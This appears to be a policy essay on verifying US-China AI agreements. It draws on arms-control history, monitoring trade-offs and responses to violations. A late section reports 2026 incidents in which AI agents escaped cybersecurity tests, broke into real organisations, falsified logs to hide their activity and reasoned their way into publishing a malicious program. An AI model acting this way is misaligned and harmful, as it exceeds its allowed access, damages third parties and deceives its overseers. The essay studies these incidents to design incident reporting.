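W(τ) is what A could get from a war or arms race against B, using whatever its inspectors had learned. The square brackets contain what B could get by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, where C is what B gets with no deal. The right side is the total value the two states have to share, now and in future. If the first two amounts add up to more than that, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the deal.

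A must see enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has seen than keep the deal. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose B would gain 6 by arming undetected and lose 4 if A caught it. A would get 5 by keeping the deal. If A turned on B, it would get 3 plus the value of the secrets its inspectors had learned.

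| Chance of catching B | B's expected gain from cheating | What A gets by turning on B, if inspectors see few secrets | What A gets by turning on B, if they see many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 80% | −2 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once monitoring reaches 60%. If inspectors see few secrets, A still prefers the deal at that level, so the deal works. If they see many, A would turn against B at any level above 50%, so no level of monitoring would be acceptable to both states.

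Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections reveal no secrets at all, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain by cheating. With near-perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had begun to arm and could respond exactly as it would have done without a deal, so A would risk nothing by trying one. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. Something must also stop states from accepting the inspections that would remove that fear.

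The proof assumes that inspectors with enough access would detect almost any cheating. That assumption is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for AI, since even inspectors with full access to a model may not be able to tell how it will behave in use. A deal on AI could therefore fail even if neither country had secrets to protect.

The trade-off is usually worse for closed societies, where the government controls the press and the army owns the sites that inspectors would visit. China fits this description better than the United States does. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and monitor, and find that a trade-off too severe for either one prevents a deal. An agreement that China found too revealing would therefore fail, however open the United States was.

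### Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States mostly took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

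Koblentz found no evidence for the more familiar explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had such weapons, and found a good deal of evidence against it.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a spy or a newspaper reader could follow the construction of a battleship for years. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since a factory making civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit them, partly to hide its low stocks of war material, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

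American and Soviet negotiators faced the same difficulty over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then had to consider Soviet inspectors doing the same in American factories. Officials called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether. In the end, each side stationed inspectors at one of the other's factories, and the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile inside its container without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and disorganisation.

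The missile talks are the best evidence for the theory because the same two countries failed with one inspection plan and succeeded with another. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds, so the new inspection plan was probably not the only reason for the success. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

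### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they limited missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute it to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same pads. A decade later its military missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets were larger and stood in the open, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

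Vaynman and Volpe place 24 weapon technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors need more access when the two are hard to tell apart. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, each visit reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
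|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or restricted visits | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no inspection system.

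A technology can move into the dead zone as it develops. Satellites had few uses in 1967, when states banned nuclear weapons in orbit and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. By the late 1970s armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also be used to wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks on such a ban failed between 1978 and 1989.

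Vaynman and Volpe expect AI software to fall in the dead zone. A program that finds military targets in photographs may look much like one that finds tumours, and an inspector who examined either closely enough to tell which it was would learn a lot about how its owner builds AI. This is a forecast from older cases, because their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors.

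AI data centres are a less hopeless case. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places them between missile silos and biotechnology in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). They are large, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. But the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency, so an inspector who came to measure one might see all three.

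Negotiators could avoid separating military from civilian use by limiting all large training runs. Coe and Vaynman mention an equivalent for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles. It would have been easy to check and would have slowed the build-up of mechanised armies, but at an enormous cost to everyone else. A cap on training would cost less, though the cost will grow as more of the economy comes to depend on new models. As AI becomes more integrated, inspections will also reveal more each year, which is a reason to settle the rules for data centres early.

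### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests for more than four years. Seismometers could detect most underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to some of the sites. That April, President John F. Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they had come down from about twenty inspections a year to seven. Khrushchev had offered three. They wrote that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

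Neither figure, seven inspections or three, came from a scientific finding. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the original twenty came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would have a 31% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better in practice, because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites. But the arithmetic doesn't make seven enough and three too few, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five.

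Kennedy thought Khrushchev had also misunderstood the American position. Khrushchev seemed to believe that an American negotiator had said two to four inspections might be enough, but the negotiator remembered mentioning only eight to ten.

Khrushchev's main worry was spying. The American ambassador reported in 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, because American officials had long seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

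In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors travelled to a site. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from near a sensitive military base, but said only that the two sides could surely work something out.

In July Khrushchev withdrew even the three inspections. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, reported assuring him that the inspectors would not spy. Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev said it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

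Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could check compliance without inspectors. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public. The arms race continued through underground tests, which became routine.

Besides the number of inspections, the two sides never settled how inspectors would work, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing however good the monitoring was. Still, the outcome is a warning for AI, because an agreement that covers only what rivals can easily check may leave out most of what worries them.

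### How doubt and fear of spying feed each other

Conservative senators demanded a test ban that nobody could evade. Critics of the ban worked out ingenious ways to cheat, such as setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavern to muffle the shock. This method could work, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and digging. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a government that was caught. Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes that instruments can reduce the uncertainty, but politicians decide how much of it is acceptable.

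He expects the same with AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size, without limiting those runs. Even then, a government afraid of spying would restrict what monitors could see, which would leave its rival less sure that it was complying. Opponents in the rival's capital would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would need more access and make the first government more afraid of spying.

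AI could make this worse by helping a rival learn more from the same data. The rival could combine even a monthly total of chip use with satellite photographs, power consumption and job advertisements to work out when a company's next model was due, or how quickly the country could turn its computers to war. It could also store the figures and analyse them again with a better model in five years. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, improved analysis can raise W, the value of turning against the other side, even when the inspectors see nothing new. A government that expects this will offer less data, so better analysis can leave inspectors with less information to examine.

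Daley's main remedy is what he calls *filterability*. Monitors should learn whether the other side is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The missile sensor of the 1980s did something like this. The sealed computer in Cankaya's system would do the same for a company's AI records, but a long series of its answers could still reveal a laboratory's pattern of work. Daley accepts that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state, or could stop spies from combining the answers with other evidence.

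Daley also wants experts whom both governments trust to test possible ways of cheating before a treaty is proposed. They would agree on their assumptions, disclose who paid them, and publish how uncertain their results were, but not instructions for cheating. An opponent who suggested a new way to cheat would then have to compare it with the test results. Scientists did similar work on monitoring nuclear tests for two decades, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests used their results. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing.

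The cycle he describes can also run in reverse. The United States sharply reduced its demands for inspections at any site once officials realised that Soviet inspectors would be coming to America too. It had made some earlier proposals insincerely, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad. If Washington proposed foreign inspectors for every large data centre, American AI companies would probably be among the first to ask for less intrusive inspections.

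The terms of a rule also affect how much doubt a government can tolerate. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a country that already faces a hundred. By the same reasoning, a rule that left both countries with strong AI could work despite some uncertainty about small violations. A total ban on a dangerous capability would need much closer monitoring, so the trade-off would arise sooner.

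### Do limits on conduct avoid the problem?

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. Outsiders can often see the effects of an action without examining the technology behind it. However, a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

Rival states can check compliance without inspections when a breach is public. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones out of a strait, each could watch the strait with its own radar without letting anyone into its bases. An attack that blacked out a city would be just as obvious, although the victim might not learn who was responsible or whether AI had carried it out.

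Rules about how a state reaches its decisions may be harder to check safely than a limit on chips. An army that proved a person had approved every target would also reveal how fast it could fight. An inspector who counts a company's chips learns how much computing it can do, but one who checks whether a new model has helped with the company's research has to look at the research. Such rules seem both to need close monitoring and to involve secrets that are unusually valuable to a rival. This is an inference from the theory, which was developed for weapons.

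Some limits on conduct avoid the trade-off because a state would gain so little by breaking them. If a state expects to lose more than it gains by trying to cheat, the right side of the transparency condition is below zero and the condition holds without any monitoring. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches may be such a case. Coe and Vaynman set these cases aside, since a state needs no agreement to stop its rival from doing something the rival would not do anyway. In practice, governments are rarely that sure of each other, or of each other's successors, so a written promise can still be useful.

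## What could a state do after a violation?

Monitoring deters a government from cheating only if its rival can respond before it benefits from cheating. The rival can complain, ask to investigate, impose penalties, break the same rule or leave the agreement. Breaking the same rule is the traditional threat between enemies, but it suits only some limits on AI. The rival also has to know whom to blame, which became harder in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

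### Responding in time

How long a government has to respond depends on what the rule forbids. If a rival needs three months to train a forbidden model, a government that finds out in the second month can still threaten penalties and perhaps get the rival to stop. If the violation is an attack that is over in an hour, the threat of punishment can only work by deterring it beforehand.

Research on verification often includes little about the response to a violation. For example, when discussing chip tampering, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mostly assumes that retaliation can deter whatever inspectors can detect. But governments sometimes know about a violation and do nothing, as the victors of the First World War did when Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. Punishment can also hurt the state that imposes it, and the evidence may come from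 a spy whom the government wants to protect. The timing can be awkward too. An official who learned of a minor breach just before the US-China trade truce expires in January might choose not to raise it.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What it can achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | Lets the other side stop without embarrassment | Easy to ignore |
| Public accusation | Warns other countries and puts pressure on the violator | May expose intelligence sources, and the violator will probably deny it |
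| Closer inspection | Can confirm or remove a suspicion | Needs the suspect's consent |
| Trade or chip restrictions | Cost the violator money or computing power | Also hurt the country that imposes them |
| Breaking the same rule | Can cancel the violator's advantage | Can escalate, or harm the country that does it |
| Withdrawal | Frees the victim from the rule | Ends any inspections and remaining restraint |

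A government would usually start near the top of the table, for example with a private protest. In 1983, a private protest under the Incidents at Sea Agreement was enough to stop the Soviet navy from harassing American ships.

The United States could punish a Chinese violation with chip restrictions, but it already uses them to stay ahead of China. Beijing might not believe that a new restriction was a punishment, or that Washington would lift it once the violation ended. A violator has little reason to change course if it expects the same restrictions either way. The United States would do better to threaten restrictions it would not otherwise want, such as limits on trade in nonsensitive goods. China could make similar threats, and could also restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

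### Did cheating end earlier agreements?

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that cheating has been less of an obstacle to new agreements than officials often suggest when they say a rival must first answer for past violations. They selected a handful of cases and did no statistical analysis, so their argument cannot show how often agreements survive a violation.

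Their main example is the Soviet Union, which by their account violated the SALT II agreement on long-range nuclear weapons by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting data from missile tests. It also broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Many Americans wanted to settle these disputes before agreeing to anything else. Instead, the American and Soviet governments went ahead with talks that led to the INF Treaty in 1987 and later to START I, and did not deal with the earlier violations until 1989.

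Egel and Vaynman write that neither violation caused the collapse of the agreement it breached. This overstates SALT II's durability. The United States never ratified the treaty, and President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations. But Reagan signed the INF Treaty the next year, which supports their broader point that cheating on one agreement need not prevent another.

They also note that few countries copied the violators. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many others to use them, and North Korea's departure from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. This is less reassuring for an agreement between only the United States and China, because if one violated it and the other did the same, no party would be complying.

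Staying in an agreement can be worthwhile even when the other side cheats. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in 2020, citing Russian violations. Egel and Vaynman think it gave up useful information, since it had relied on the flights in 2014 when responding to Russian activities in Ukraine. The United States could also share the results with allies without revealing its own intelligence sources. By the same reasoning, Washington might keep exchanging AI incident reports with Beijing even if it suspected some were incomplete.

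An agreement can include penalties that do not end it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a member could accuse Iran of a serious breach and bring back United Nations sanctions through a procedure called *snapback*. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so Iran's friends on the Council could not block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025, and the sanctions returned, but Iran did not go back to the deal's limits. An automatic penalty solves the problem of governments failing to act, but it must still be large enough to change the violator's mind.

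The United States and China could attach a similar provision to an AI agreement. For example, some of the tariff terms they discussed in September could lapse if either side refused an agreed inquiry, and return once it cooperated. But a dispute about AI could then disrupt trade that both countries want to protect.

### When breaking the same rule works

Responding in kind works best when breaking a rule gives one side an advantage that the other can cancel by doing the same, as with drones that choose their own targets. The threat of such a response could also support a rule that companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. If one country let its companies stop waiting, the other could do the same, though both would then have less time to check new models for faults.

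The threat to retaliate in kind is much more dangerous for attacks on civilian systems. Suppose an AI-run attack cut off power to Chicago and the United States responded by blacking out Shanghai. This would not restore power in Chicago, and China might respond again. In The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The threat of a matching blackout may still deter an attack, but a government that has just been attacked would have good reasons not to carry out the threat. It could instead disable the servers used in the attack, bring charges or impose sanctions.

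A state that responds to unsafe deployment by deploying unsafely itself mainly harms its own people. If a Chinese company released a model without the tests both governments had promised, an American company that skipped the tests too would expose its customers to faults the tests might have caught. It might still skip them to avoid falling behind, but that would be a commercial decision and would hardly punish China. The US government could instead keep the Chinese model out of government offices and American businesses, though it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

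Withholding incident reports is also a poor response to a rival that withholds its own, because each government would then know less about dangers from the other's companies that could affect it.

### Who is responsible when an AI agent breaks in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says all the evidence suggests that they went to extreme lengths to solve the test. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun investigating when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

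Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out about its agent's intrusion. OpenAI says its own security team noticed the activity. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s broader review found more AI agent escape incidents*, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised what its agent had done only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, contacted the FBI and gone public. OpenAI called that report inaccurate but did not respond when asked what was wrong with it.

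Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how its models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. The models had reached the internet through a mistake in the test setup, not by forcing their way out. Their instructions said they had no internet access, and they took the real companies for part of the exercise. Two of the three victims had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which it had missed because it relied on AI to search the records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

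Other developers may have had similar incidents without knowing it. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, points out in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found its cases only because it looked for them. He thinks nobody knows how common such hacking is.

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese state laboratory, its staff would have seen a skilled attack originating from an American company. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators often treat such concealment as a sign of a deliberate operation, but no government or employee had ordered this attack.

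The same damage could come from at least four sources, and a fair response would differ for each:

- A government that orders an attack has broken any promise not to make one.
- A company that lets an agent escape may have been careless, and its government may have failed to supervise it.
- A criminal may have downloaded an open model, leaving the developer with no way to stop the attack.
- A government may order an attack and blame a company or a criminal.

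International law generally holds a government responsible for what its own agencies do and for what a company does on its orders, but not for everything a private company does. If two governments promised not to attack power grids, a private company's AI agent could therefore escape and black out a city without either government breaking the promise.

Negotiators could agree on duties that don't depend on intent. Each government would promise to make its companies contain their models, report escapes quickly, stop the agents and help the victim investigate. If an American AI agent caused damage in China, Beijing would have to show only that Washington had failed to do one of these things, not that anyone had planned an attack.

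Australia is considering a similar approach for companies, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website there in June. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent apparently broke no existing law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

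### How the incident channel could handle an escape

The Australian case shows how long a warning can take to arrive, even from an American company to a friendly government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. On 19 June an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and Australian staff saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach itself.

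The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticised the company in public, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. A breach of a Chinese power company would be far more serious, and Beijing would probably take its complaint to Washington.

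Suppose an American company discovers that one of its agents has entered the control network of a power company in China. The planned US-China channel could handle it in five steps:

1. The company shuts down the agent and tells the US government. American law would need to require this report.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on.
3. If it is, they send a short warning within hours. It says which network the agent entered, whether any copies are still running, and which internet addresses the Chinese company should block.
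4. China checks the warning against its own records and replies. Its leaders avoid retaliating while the technical staff work.
5. Over the following days, the two sides exchange evidence and agree on repairs, compensation or changes at the American company.

The second step needs a sensible threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would miss an agent that is inside a power network but has not yet done anything, which is what China would most want to know about. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the proposed notices could also cover autonomous actions that the other side might mistake for an attack. This would be a better test, and it would still exclude minor misbehaviour, such as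 OpenAI's agents leaving messages for one another on Polish technology workers' websites.

The two governments would need different evidence from each other:

| What they need to establish | What the United States could provide | What China could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was it? | The company's records of the accounts and servers it used | Times and addresses from the power company's logs |
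| Did anyone order the attack? | The agent's instructions and a transcript of its work | Signs of what it was looking for |
| Is it over? | Evidence that the company has stopped every copy | Any further activity on the network |
| What did it change or take? | The commands it gave and the files it copied | A list of the damage |

A transcript can reveal the reasoning behind an agent's actions. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model reasoned that publishing a malicious program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real. But a government could forge a transcript, or order an attack and describe it to the agent as a test. Hashes stored at the time, like those Gubrud and Altmann propose for drone attacks, could show that nobody had altered the transcript later. The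 company would also have to keep its records where the agent could not reach them.

Neither side would want to hand over everything, because China could learn how the model hacks from a full transcript, and the United States could find weaknesses in the power company's network from its logs. Anthropic said it could release only one of its transcripts at first, lightly redacted, because it had to protect the affected organisations. The two governments could begin by exchanging times, addresses and hashes, then let a few technical staff from both countries examine the rest together without taking copies. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

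China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring a deliberate attack would do China 5 units of harm by inviting more attacks, and that retaliating for an accident would do it 15. China should then retaliate only if it thinks the chance that the attack was deliberate is above 75%. Suppose it puts that chance at 80% before any warning. If an innocent government would always send a warning and an attacker would send a false one half the time, a warning lowers the chance to 67%, and China should wait. If attackers always sent false warnings, a warning would be worthless because the chance would stay at 80%. The most persuasive warning therefore includes something an attacker would not want to reveal, such as how the agent got in and how to remove it.

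Governments also need a reason to report early. In Australia, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, and the United States and China could do the same for each other. The protection would need a limit, because a government could otherwise excuse repeated attacks as accidents. After a second or third escape from the same company, the victim could reasonably impose a penalty without proving that anyone intended the harm.
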